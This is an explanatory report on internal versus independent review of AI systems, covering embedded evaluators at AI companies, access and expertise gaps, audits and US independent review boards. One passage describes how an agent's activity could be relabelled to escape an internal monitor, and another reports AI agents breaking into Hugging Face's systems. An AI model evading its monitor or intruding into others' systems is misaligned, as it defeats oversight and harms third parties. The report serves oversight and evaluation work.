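In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to employees'. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its risk-assessment staff. Such "embedded" evaluators could, in principle, learn what insiders know and still be as free to object as outsiders. Other industries have similar arrangements. For example, the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

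Embedded evaluators have no vote on whether a project should go ahead, so their work is not a full ethics review. But their experience helps show whether outsiders can learn enough about a developer to judge it.

The first trials suggest that outside reviewers can find faults that internal teams miss. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The system watched only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The evaluator could change a single setting to relabel an agent's activity so that the monitor no longer covered it. METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic's employees had that knowledge, but the vulnerabilities METR reported were previously unknown.

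The second trial came after AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated in July and August. They had planned two days on site but stayed for six because they needed to clarify how OpenAI had compiled the data and request more complete records. They could have asked the same questions by correspondence, though probably with longer delays.

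Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers could redact sensitive information, but evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions matter to their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board of directors or another oversight body.

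The same paper discusses how long-term access can weaken independence. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may become reluctant to criticise them, or may hope for a job at the company. Rotating evaluators would help with the first problem, and a waiting period before they can join the company would help with the second, but both measures make it harder to recruit and keep scarce experts. An easier safeguard is to have colleagues who work elsewhere check the findings.

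#### The Accenture partnership

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would provide some of the embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The evaluators' tasks will include testing models and their safeguards.

Accenture already had a large commercial interest in Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A critical report could therefore hurt a product that another part of Accenture helps clients adopt. This is hard to reconcile with Charnock et al.'s minimum conditions for independence, which include avoiding significant commercial ties to the developer. Anthropic also pays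 Accenture for the evaluation, although Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

METR, by contrast, relies on donations, which makes its position safer than Accenture's. AI companies have given it access to their models, but each can choose whether to invite it back, so its position is not fully secure.

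#### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the negotiations said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach competitors. This concern is reasonable, but a method that a company wants to hide from rivals may also be the evidence readers need to judge a model's risks.

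One proposal in the talks would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make it harder to compare companies, which is one of the main reasons to use an outside body. Another proposal would have had company employees observe the evaluators at work, which could discourage other staff from speaking candidly to the evaluators.

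Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work with employee-like access and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could still require redactions.

Anthropic soon used that right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed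 material. Readers still can't see much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions, so they have to take its judgement on trust.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) objects to the embedded model more generally. It argues that the model normalises evaluation on developers' terms and draws attention towards a few leading companies and catastrophic risks. An evaluator inside Anthropic would learn little about how an employer uses the company's AI model to reject job applicants. Embedded evaluation may well be the best way to check a developer's internal safeguards, but it can't replace review of the products that other organisations build.

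#### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

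The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have legitimate rules about confidential information, and an employee can break them while raising a legitimate concern. On either account, employees who deal with outside evaluators now know that a dispute over what they share can end in dismissal. Members of an internal ethics committee would face the same risk, although the three did not serve as one. A developer that wants candid reviews should therefore agree in writing, before the evaluators arrive, on what staff may tell them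 and who resolves disputes.

### Conditions that favour outside review

The case for external review is strongest when a project could cause severe or irreversible harm, because a second, independent judgement may catch a mistake that can't be undone later. If a system recommends films people don't like, an internal committee can notice the complaints and have the team fix it. But if the committee wrongly approves an automated decision to withhold urgent treatment, it may learn of its mistake only after somebody has died.

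Kalkar and colleagues add criteria for requiring independent verification: the use of sensitive data, the system's autonomy, the number and vulnerability of the people affected, and whether those people can challenge a decision. They apply these criteria to how a system is used, not to the model alone, so the same model might need no outside check when it drafts emails but need one when it screens job applicants.

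A developer also needs outside help if it has no competent committee. A competent committee understands the system and the people it affects, and has the power to change the project. A hospital's committee may be excellent at judging drug trials but have nobody who can question a claim about training data. Sometimes one outside adviser can fill such a gap. If the committee lacks several kinds of expertise, or management routinely ignores it, the developer should send the whole project for outside review. A company with a steady flow of similar projects may do better to build a good internal committee and use outside reviewers in the meantime.

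A competent internal committee is not enough when there is a direct commercial conflict of interest. Most projects are meant to make money, so an ordinary profit motive does not by itself justify outside review. The conflict becomes serious when rejecting a project would threaten a large contract, the company's main product or the income of the people who control the committee. Outside review helps only if the new reviewer does not share that interest, which is why Accenture's position matters.

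Public trust is another reason to prefer outside review, since an internal committee's decision may fail to persuade the public even when it is sound. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed down. Outside review does not guarantee trust, however. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that few people trust either the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it. If public trust is the aim, the reviewers should include people from outside the AI field and publish their reasons.

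When several organisations build a system together, each may assume that another has reviewed it. DeepMind's use of NHS patient records shows that a joint project can go ahead without approval from a research ethics committee. Separate committees may also approve separate parts without anyone considering how the parts work together. The partners could choose one of their own committees to lead, which is quick, but its members would have to judge their employer's partners and perhaps its competitors. An outside body is better placed to examine the whole project.

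#### The Virginia survey

Virginia has studied when people working on AI policy should turn to independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that assess AI systems and that a public authority recognises as competent. In 2026 the Virginia General Assembly ordered a state commission to examine whether IVOs would be useful and what a framework for them would cost. The *IVO Study Report* (2026), which Smith, McKenzie and Jones of Virginia State University prepared for the commission, includes a survey.

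Kalkar and colleagues report that respondents found IVOs useful mainly for high-risk uses of AI, where harm could be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was insufficient. Respondents rated a hybrid of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms.

Kalkar and her co-authors cite these results without giving the number of respondents or the method used to recruit and question them, so the survey is weak evidence of what experts or the public think. Respondents also only predicted which model would catch more harm, and nobody compared the harms each model had actually caught.

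There are better reasons to combine internal and external review than to rely on either alone. Internal reviewers can ask for changes while they are still easy to make, and external reviewers can check the decisions in which insiders have the most to lose. The main danger is that each group leaves the difficult questions to the other, so a developer should decide in advance which reviewer can stop the project.

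### Choosing a reviewer for two projects

A developer can turn these conditions into a short procedure and use it before the design is fixed:

1. Ask whether the project could cause severe or irreversible harm. If it could, get outside approval before anyone uses the system.
2. Check whether the internal committee has the necessary expertise and can change or stop the project. If it lacks one area of knowledge, bring in an adviser. If the gaps are larger, commission an outside review.
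3. Work out who would lose most from a refusal. If those people control the committee, give the final decision to an outsider with no similar interest.
4. Ask whether customers, patients or the public need to rely on the result. If they do, use outside reviewers and publish their reasons.
5. List the organisations involved. If there are several, appoint one body to examine the whole system, and normally choose an outside one.

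An internal review is enough unless any of these steps calls for an outside one. Even then, the internal committee should start its work early. The developer should repeat the procedure when the system's use changes.

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to predict how many loaves each shop will sell. A bad forecast leaves empty shelves or wasted bread, but staff can correct the order the next day. The chain has an internal committee that includes a data scientist, a lawyer and a shop manager and has the power to stop the project. Nobody's career depends on the forecasts, outsiders don't need to rely on them, and the chain builds the system alone. An outside review would add cost and delay for very little benefit.

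Outside review could become preferable if the chain later used the same forecasts to cancel employees' shifts at short notice. A wrong forecast could then cost somebody a day's pay. An internal committee would need a member who understands employment conditions, and if the savings on wages were large, managers would have a strong interest in getting the committee's approval. Staff would also have good reason to want an outsider's opinion.

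Suppose an ambulance service and a software company build a system that uses speech recognition to rank emergency calls by urgency. It could rank a caller with a strong accent too low, and the patient could die before an ambulance arrives. The ambulance service's committee understands emergency medicine but has never tested speech recognition. The company's committee understands the technology, but the company needs the contract. The public has to trust the service, and two organisations share responsibility for the system. Every step of the procedure therefore favours outside review.

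The company's internal committee can still check early on whether the training calls include enough accents, and the ambulance service's internal committee can examine whether dispatchers will feel free to overrule the ranking. An outside body should then review the whole system. The partners could agree in their contract that the system can't rank live calls for dispatchers without the reviewer's approval. If they can't find a qualified reviewer, they can run the system on recorded calls and compare its rankings with the dispatchers' decisions while they keep looking.

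## How gaps in expertise and access affect the quality of review

Independent reviewers can still make bad decisions because they don't understand the system, which is a gap in expertise, or because the developer hasn't shown them enough of it, which is a gap in access. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a leading specialist reading the same application would have found the problem the committee missed. If so, the committee lacked expertise; if not, it lacked access.

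An algorithm used in US healthcare shows how either gap could lead to the same mistake. It was meant to find the patients who most needed care, and it used past healthcare costs to measure need. Black patients had historically cost less than white patients, so the algorithm wrongly rated them as lower risk. It affected millions of people, and its results improved only when cost was no longer used to measure need.

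Suppose an ethics committee had reviewed the algorithm before anyone used it. Members with no technical training might have asked whether the data included patients' race and approved the project when told it did not. A statistician would probably have asked what the algorithm predicted. But if the application had mentioned only "health risk" and the company had refused to share the specification, the statistician could not have found the flaw either.

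### The mistakes each gap can cause

| Mistake | With too little expertise | With too little access |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a harmful project | Members don't realise that cost is a poor measure of need | Members can't see that the algorithm predicts cost |
| Blocking a harmless project | Members mistake a routine robustness test for an attack | Members never see the test results that would reassure them |
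| Asking the wrong questions | Members correct the consent form and overlook harm to a group | Members ask only about the parts the developer chose to describe |
| Accepting the developer's account | Members can't challenge the explanation | Members can't check it |

Participants in Oxford's 2024 workshop worried that ethics review could be unnecessarily strict as well as too lenient. Kerasidou and colleagues report that the participants discussed adversarial learning, in which researchers feed a system malicious input to find its weaknesses and make it more robust. A committee member unfamiliar with the technique could mistake a plan to corrupt data on purpose for misconduct. Committees need enough expertise to tell this kind of mistake from a real objection. One ethical analysis, for example, suggested that such methods might be acceptable for developing facial recognition but not for medical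 AI.

Committees may ask about consent and overlook harm to groups because they are familiar with privacy issues. Kerasidou et al. report that the Ada Lovelace Institute found that many AI researchers and committees turn to data protection law when they have no specific guidance on AI. The institute warned that this could reduce ethics to "narrower issues of data governance". The healthcare algorithm could have passed a strict privacy review, with no names in the data, secure storage and a lawful reason for using the records.

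Gaps in expertise and access also make each other worse. Reviewers who don't know that an algorithm's target matters won't request the document that defines it, and the developer can then truthfully say it answered every question.

### What is known about committees' expertise

Oxford's response is some evidence that ethics committees need help. The university employs many AI researchers, yet it is setting up the specialist panel, and the workshop also recommended training for committee members and research into which types of AI project are high-risk. Committees with fewer experts nearby probably need at least as much support. The Chinese ethicist Liu Junrong describes committees in China as uneven in competence, which also suggests that some need help.

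This evidence is limited. The workshop lasted half a day and involved one university. Four committee members and four researchers prepared comments in advance, and all 25 people who wrote the resulting article took part. They reported what seemed to work badly, but did not count how many projects the committees had wrongly approved or delayed. Committee members may also misjudge their own competence, because people who miss a problem usually don't know there was one.

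A stronger test would be to give several committees the same AI proposal with a known flaw and count how many notice it. Their decisions would be a less useful measure, because committees can disagree on values alone.

Technical knowledge is only part of the expertise a committee needs. Respondents to the Virginia survey on independent verification organisations rated it the most important condition for credible verification, but Kalkar and colleagues argue that reviewers also need to know how to interview people and how the workplace or service in question operates, and sometimes need members from the affected community. In one project cited by Davis and colleagues, checking an AI system that read medical scans required a radiologist and a data scientist to spend hours together going through every case the system got wrong. The data scientist could see that the system had failed but needed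 the radiologist to judge whether the failure would matter to a patient.

Reviewers also tend to examine what they know how to measure. Of the 58 documents on AI audits that Davis and her colleagues reviewed, 69% covered technical performance, but only 7% covered oversight, meaning whether it is clear who can overrule the system and whether they do. An ethics committee made up of engineers could also neglect oversight.

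#### Using data access committees

Medical databases often have their own committees that decide who may use the records, and there is a good case for giving these data access committees part of the ethics review. Researchers who can skip ethics review because their data has no names still have to request the data, so data access committees see projects that never reach an ethics committee. Their members usually know the technology and the rules on data sharing, and many committees already question uses that could harm or offend a community.

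In a small research group, the data access committee may be one or two people who run the project themselves and have an interest in how others use the data. Data specialists may also fail to anticipate harm to groups they don't know. Patients and other lay members could help, especially if they have a full vote rather than a token role. A data access committee can only review projects that need its data, so a company that trains a hiring tool on its own records doesn't have to apply to one.

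### How much access reviewers need

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, published a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation in 2025, called AEF-1. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise what it requires:

- enough technical access, at minimum the ability to put open-ended queries to the system, and ideally access to its internal workings
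- enough computing power to repeat tests and follow up unexpected results
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- freedom to choose the scope and methods and to decide how to present the results
- openness about the methods.

According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include METR, the research organisation RAND and a group at Princeton University, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions. The conditions are modest, even though evaluators have an interest in asking for generous access. Without time to repeat a test, for example, an evaluator can't tell a real fault from a chance result.

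Many ethics committees would fall short of these conditions. A committee reviewing an application may be unable to query the system because it doesn't exist yet. Relying on the application alone is reasonable before work begins, when the main question is whether to start, but much less so at a follow-up review, when the committee could ask for a demonstration and try some difficult cases itself.

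A list of conditions can also create false confidence. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of software that helps forensic laboratories interpret DNA evidence, and describes how an audit can comply with a standard yet fail to achieve what the standard's creators wanted, while making an inadequate system look credible. A developer could similarly satisfy the wording of a requirement by offering query access and two weeks of testing, but leave reviewers unable to answer the review's main question.

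#### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. At higher levels, they accept fewer of the company's claims without checking them and examine more of the organisation. At the highest level, AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

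When the proposal appeared in January 2026, the best existing audits reached AAL-1. The proposal recommends that level as a starting point for developers of highly capable AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at AAL-2 would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

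The embedded evaluators at Anthropic probably have more access than was normal when the proposal was published. But an assurance level describes only what the auditors saw, and readers may see much less, as readers of METR's October report did.

Ethics committees could adopt a simpler version with little effort by stating, with each decision, whether they had only read the application or had also questioned the team, seen test data or tried the system. A hospital that received an approval based on paperwork alone would then know to run its own tests.

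#### Legal rights of access

European law gives public authorities more access than it gives private reviewers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but defines this only in general terms. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, described a more detailed draft rule on the European Commission's own evaluations. The draft includes access to the hosting infrastructure and to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as well as every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. Such a rule would make it harder for a developer to delay the Commission with a legal dispute over what it must hand over, but it would give no new rights to a hospital's ethics committee.

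### How much access reviewers get

Davis and her co-authors compared AI audits with those in aerospace. Most of the AI audits had no independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. More than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was.

Davis et al. also report that nearly 75% of audits are internal, and attribute this to limited access to data and model details. But about 26% of the documents discuss outside suppliers, and the 75% may simply be the documents that don't, which would make it a poor measure of who carried out the audits. Most of the documents also only propose methods, and the search took place in November 2024, well before embedded evaluators were introduced. The review is therefore better evidence of what researchers designed than of what companies now do.

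Still, the explanation is plausible, because audits are easiest for people who already have the data. Limited access narrowed the scope of two of the audits. An audit of the hiring company Pymetrics covered a single product because the auditors could not get access to the company's other tools. In an ethics audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied some of the data and models, which limited what both the company and its auditors could examine.

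Medical device makers, like AI developers, have trade secrets, but under a programme shared by several countries, authorities get full access to the systems they audit. Confidentiality is a reason to control how reviewers handle information, but it doesn't justify withholding it altogether.

#### Expertise without control

Adan and her co-authors ask who can evaluate AI independently. They distinguish the authority to design an evaluation from control over the resources it needs, such as computing power, funding and access to the models. They apply this distinction to 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025.

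African researchers who designed an evaluation but relied on resources controlled by others were at best partly independent. For example, an African research community designed the Uhura benchmark and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly with free credits from OpenAI. The community could test only what the companies' public interfaces allowed. Only two projects were highly independent. One had a foundation grant for its computing, and the other used its university's hardware and some rented capacity.

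Money was not always the obstacle to designing and analysing studies locally. A study of fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries used only a single consumer-grade graphics card. It credited ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions with collecting the images, but the design and analysis took place elsewhere.

The paper's most useful evidence for ethics review comes from three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In each test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the 2025 test of AI agents, but the records do not show it running any model. The automated scoring in that test was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff knew Kiswahili and were the most likely to notice errors in it, but they did not control the scoring tools. No Indian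 institute took part.

The researchers caution that their documents can't show whether this division of work caused the errors or whether Kenya chose its role. Canada, a rich country, did not run any models either. The link between resources and independence is partly true by definition, because the paper counts being able to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Even so, the Kiswahili case shows that a review team with both expertise and access can still miss problems if the people with the expertise are not the people with the access.

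### Michigan's unemployment agency

In 2013 Michigan automated its reviews of unemployment claims with a system called MiDAS. According to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the state accused more than 40,000 people of misrepresentation in the first two years and demanded roughly five times what they had received in benefits. The state's auditor general later reviewed 22,000 cases marked as fraud and found that 93% of them, more than 20,000, involved no fraud.

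An outside reviewer with access to individual cases could find a very high error rate. In later audits, getting data from the agency was much harder. Kalkar and colleagues, citing a 2026 study by Escher, Banovic and Green, report that the agency relied on its software supplier, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests. The agency failed to give the auditor general credible and complete responses to requests for data on time, which impeded the audits.

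The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) described the same dependence in a December 2023 response to auditors, blaming its ageing system and its reliance on the supplier for its difficulty in making necessary changes. The radio station WKAR (2023) reported that in a dispute in January 2023, the agency's director, Dale, accused auditors of changing the scope of their work and penalising the agency for not providing data it was still working through, though the dispute may not have concerned one of the audits in the Escher study. In *audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023), the agency promised that a new $78 million system would give it easier access to its own data.

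Nobody in Michigan may have tried to hide anything, but an agency that can't extract its own records leaves an auditor in much the same position as one that refuses to share them. The best time to prevent this is before the purchase, when the supplier still wants the contract. A public body could require the supplier to give reviewers complete case data within a fixed period, at an agreed price, and could test this with a sample request before launch.

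*Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports an independent audit of a public employment agency. The researchers had records of five years of real decisions, so they could compare demographic groups at each stage of recruitment and over time. They note that independent evaluations of working public-sector systems are still fairly rare.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for missing expertise is to bring in a consultant. A statistician could have told a committee that past healthcare costs are a poor measure of medical need. But consultants normally have no vote, as under China's 2026 rules, and members may ignore their advice or fail to see why it matters. Or members may defer to the consultant as the only person who understands the system. In either case, the consultant should put the advice in writing, and the committee should give reasons if it doesn't follow it.

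A specialised panel can serve many committees, which makes better use of scarce experts. Oxford's panel is also meant to help develop risk levels so that committees can recognise difficult projects, because a committee that doesn't notice a problem won't ask for help with it. However, a panel can become a bottleneck, and its members may think alike. Kalkar and her co-authors report that AI evaluators and the staff of leading AI companies often belong to the same professional and social circles. A panel drawn from those circles could overlook the same risks as the developer.

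An AI model could also help a committee by explaining a technical application or suggesting questions, but it can't make up for missing access if it sees only the application. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using AI to analyse or summarise material too sensitive for auditors to see directly. That would give reviewers some information they could not otherwise get, but they would need good reason to trust the summary.

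#### Shared files

Access is especially difficult when one company builds a product on another's model. Kalkar et al. distinguish upstream information, such as how the developer trained and tested the model, from downstream information, such as complaints and records of how people use the product. A small company making a hiring tool has some downstream information but very little upstream information.

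A model's developer could help by preparing a single set of technical documents to share with every reviewer who examines a product built on the model. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give some information to companies that build on them, while protecting trade secrets. Reviewers could read the most sensitive parts of the documents in a secure environment that prevents copying, and could lose their official status if they leaked anything.

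The developer still writes the file, so reviewers need a way to check at least some of it. The file can also go out of date when the model is next updated. Reviewers can't settle whether a particular use is acceptable from the file alone, because the same model may be reliable at summarising job applications but unreliable at ranking them.

If a developer refuses a reviewer's request for evidence, somebody has to decide whether the refusal is reasonable. Kalkar and colleagues propose that reviewers list the evidence they need before they start, and that a public or other oversight body check that the list is proportionate. The developer could offer an alternative, such as a secure demonstration instead of a copy of the data. If the two sides still disagreed, an independent arbitrator would make a binding decision. EU law has a similar arrangement for researchers who request data from large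 online platforms. An internal committee has no such arbitrator, and the managers who want the project approved will probably decide the dispute.

#### A finding of "insufficient evidence"

Some evidence will always be missing. Kalkar and her co-authors propose that a reviewer should be able to reach a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence. The reviewer's report would state what passed, what failed and what the reviewer could not assess. Otherwise a reviewer may only be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase they quote from the Virginia report.

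Suppose a company has run ten tests of its hiring tool, and one shows that the tool scores older women lower. If the reviewer has to pass or fail the tool using only what the company provides, the company can submit the other nine results and expect to pass. A reviewer who had asked in advance for results by age and sex would see the gap and fail the tool.

If customers treat a finding of "insufficient evidence" as a minor formality, a company that expects to fail will still hide the bad result. The finding should therefore block approval just as a failure would, at least for uses that could seriously harm people. The company could then reopen the case by supplying the missing evidence.

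This is harsh on a developer that can't get the evidence, perhaps because a much larger supplier refuses to provide it. The report should therefore state whether the information does not exist, the developer could not get it, or somebody withheld it, and who that was, so that customers can put pressure on the right company. Reviewers could also misuse the finding to avoid a difficult decision or hide their own lack of expertise, so they should have to name the missing evidence and explain how it could change their conclusion.

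### Whether outside bodies know more than developers

Whether an outside body has more expertise than the developer that uses it depends largely on how big the developer is and whether the developer builds its own models.

The largest AI companies generally know far more about their own systems than any outsider. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of these companies, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims, supplement expertise and add independent methods. Its members have an interest in giving outsiders a supporting role, but the description is probably fair with regard to technical knowledge. Outsiders can add specialised knowledge, for instance of biological weapons, and may notice problems the company's team has missed, as METR did when it found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring system. A general ethics body with no AI specialists would have been unlikely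 to find that flaw.

The engineers at a medium-sized company that trains its own specialised models know the product and its data, but the company may have nobody who works full-time on ethics, discrimination law or the design of fair tests. An outside body is likely to know more about these subjects but less about the system. The company should have its engineers attend the reviewers' discussion of the project and leave before the reviewers decide.

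A small company that builds on somebody else's model usually has the most to gain from outside review, because a good outside body will probably know more than the company about nearly everything except the product and its users. The same is true of many hospitals and public agencies that buy AI systems, whose staff understand their service but depend on a supplier for the technology. Outside expertise solves only part of the problem, because neither these customers nor their reviewer can see how the supplier built the model. An outside body that reviews products for dozens of such customers could request the information once on behalf of all of them, and a large supplier would find that harder to ignore than a request from one small company.

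## What independent boards in medical research show

Independent IRBs offer the longest record of what happens when organisations pay outsiders for ethics review. The first opened in 1968, and they now handle about half of US research on experimental drugs. China's service centres for AI and the evaluators embedded in AI companies began only in 2026.

The most detailed account of independent boards is *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO analysed federal data on registered boards, drug studies and inspections. It also questioned 11 experts, 11 organisations that run boards (six of them independent) and seven other interested organisations.

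### How ethics review became an industry

In 1981 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended its review requirement to studies outside institutions such as hospitals. Doctors in private practice who wanted to test a drug now needed a review board and usually had none, so independent boards opened to serve them. Demand grew as drug companies paid for more trials. By about 1989 the companies' spending on clinical trials exceeded the whole budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research.

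Independent boards' clients are mostly drug companies and the contractors that run trials for them, but universities and hospitals also send them some studies to review. One hospital board told GAO that it might send later-stage trials to an independent board and review its own researchers' studies itself. The client pays for the review, and some companies that run boards also sell other services, such as advice on trial design.

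A drug company loses money while a trial waits for approval, so speed became a selling point for review boards. According to *Institutional Review Board Assessment* (Rosenfeld, 2020), commercial boards competed on smooth handling of applications and quick responses. In GAO's small sample, four independent boards took about a week to give an application its first review, while three boards affiliated with a university, hospital or similar institution took three to eight weeks. Final approval took about three weeks at two independent boards and about 18 weeks at two affiliated boards. Independent boards often meet at least weekly and pay their members, while most members of affiliated boards are volunteers with other jobs.

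These times may exaggerate the difference. Rosenfeld points out that some boards start counting when an application arrives and others only when their staff consider it complete. University boards may also handle riskier studies, or have to wait for a separate scientific review.

Federal policy brought independent boards more work. A trial at 30 hospitals used to need approval from as many as 30 committees. In 2006 FDA recommended that one board review a trial for all its sites. NIH has expected this of the studies it funds since 2018, and the Common Rule has required it for much federally supported research since 2020. Any type of board can serve as the single reviewer, but independent boards generally had more staff and more experience with multi-site studies. Federal officials also made clear that a university would not be liable if an outside board broke the rules, which removed one reason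 to keep reviews in-house.

Running independent boards became profitable enough to attract private equity firms, which buy companies, often merge them, and later sell them. WCG formed in 2012 when Western IRB, the oldest independent board, merged with Copernicus Group, and it has since bought four more boards. Advarra formed in 2017 from Chesapeake and Schulman, which had already bought six boards between them, and it later bought three more. In 2021 WCG and Advarra handled about 92% of the investigational drug research that independent boards reviewed, which was roughly 44% of all investigational drug research in FDA's data.

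Concentration has mixed effects. A very large board depends less on any one client, so it may find it easier to refuse one. But a fault in its procedures affects a large share of the country's drug trials, and clients have few alternatives of similar size.

### How closely the government watches

GAO counted about 2,300 boards in April 2021, run by about 1,800 organisations. This is far below Jordan's figure for the whole register because GAO included only US boards with an active registration and at least one federally regulated study in the previous year. Universities ran 56% of these boards, and only 2% were independent. But the independent boards' share of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards.

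The data on drug studies have gaps because researchers submit them voluntarily and medical devices are not included. The pandemic also disrupted universities and hospitals in 2020 and 2021, which may have inflated the independent boards' share. But the growth began well before then, and a later FDA assessment also found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research the FDA regulates.

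Two agencies oversee the boards. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year and reached about 13% of the organisations each year. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees research that the federal health department supports, averaged seven a year and reached less than 1%. OHRP's authority over independent boards was unclear until 2018, so it did not complete a routine inspection of one until 2022. That inspection found breaches of the rules.

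The agencies also relied partly on unreliable data to choose whom to inspect. One organisation with eight boards listed its combined number of studies under each board, so it appeared to review eight times as many studies as it did.

Inspectors mainly check whether a board follows the required procedures. In FDA's warning letters and similar notices, the most common problems were poor minutes and missing written procedures, but a board can keep good records and still make bad decisions. GAO concluded that neither agency had assessed how well boards protect people, and it could not do so itself.

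By December 2025, GAO counted one of its four recommendations as fully implemented. FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years, after finding that they made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times the current number. OHRP was still improving its register and developing a way to choose boards by risk, and said that staff cuts had slowed the work.

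GAO closed its recommendation to convene experts on how to measure boards' effectiveness. The experts met in 2023 and 2024, but the health department adopted no new measure.

### A fake study and a fake board

GAO had earlier tested the system undercover. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress how investigators made up both a company with a mailbox for an address and a researcher with a forged medical licence. The company's product, a device to help women heal after surgery, matched FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent the study to three independent boards, which they chose partly because the boards required little initial paperwork.

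One board approved the study unanimously after asking for minor changes, such as a consent form in simpler language. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". Nobody at the board checked FDA's public database to verify the investigators' claim that FDA had already cleared the device. The other two boards asked for material that the investigators could not fake convincingly, such as the results of animal tests mentioned in the application. A member of one of these boards called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

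Coast IRB, the board that approved the study, announced in April 2009 that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. In a statement quoted by ProPublica, Coast said it had thought its members' professional credentials protected the system well.

The investigators also registered a fictitious board, and the health department gave it a number and listed it online. The investigators advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent them a plan to add a clinic to its trials of invasive surgery. Five other companies enquired. The department also accepted the fake device company's formal commitment to follow the research rules, although the company had named the fake board as its reviewer. Officials said that they did not check whether registrations were true and would not think it worthwhile even with more staff. OHRP later added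 a notice to its website that registration does not indicate competence.

Three boards are too few to estimate how often such a study would be approved, and no university board received it, so the test can't show whether independent boards are worse than university boards. The test did show that a company can find a lenient board by trying several, since it needs only one approval.

### Commercial, academic and government boards compared

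Researchers have had limited success in comparing the types of board directly. *When IRBs Say No to Participating in Research about Single IRBs* (Klitzman, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt made between 2015 and 2017. The researchers asked 49 boards that reviewed studies on behalf of many sites to let them observe two meetings and interview staff and members. Nine of the 11 academic boards and four of the eight government boards took part in some way, but only seven of the 30 commercial boards did. The four largest commercial boards all declined. Some administrators were interested, but their companies' owners saw no business advantage in taking part.

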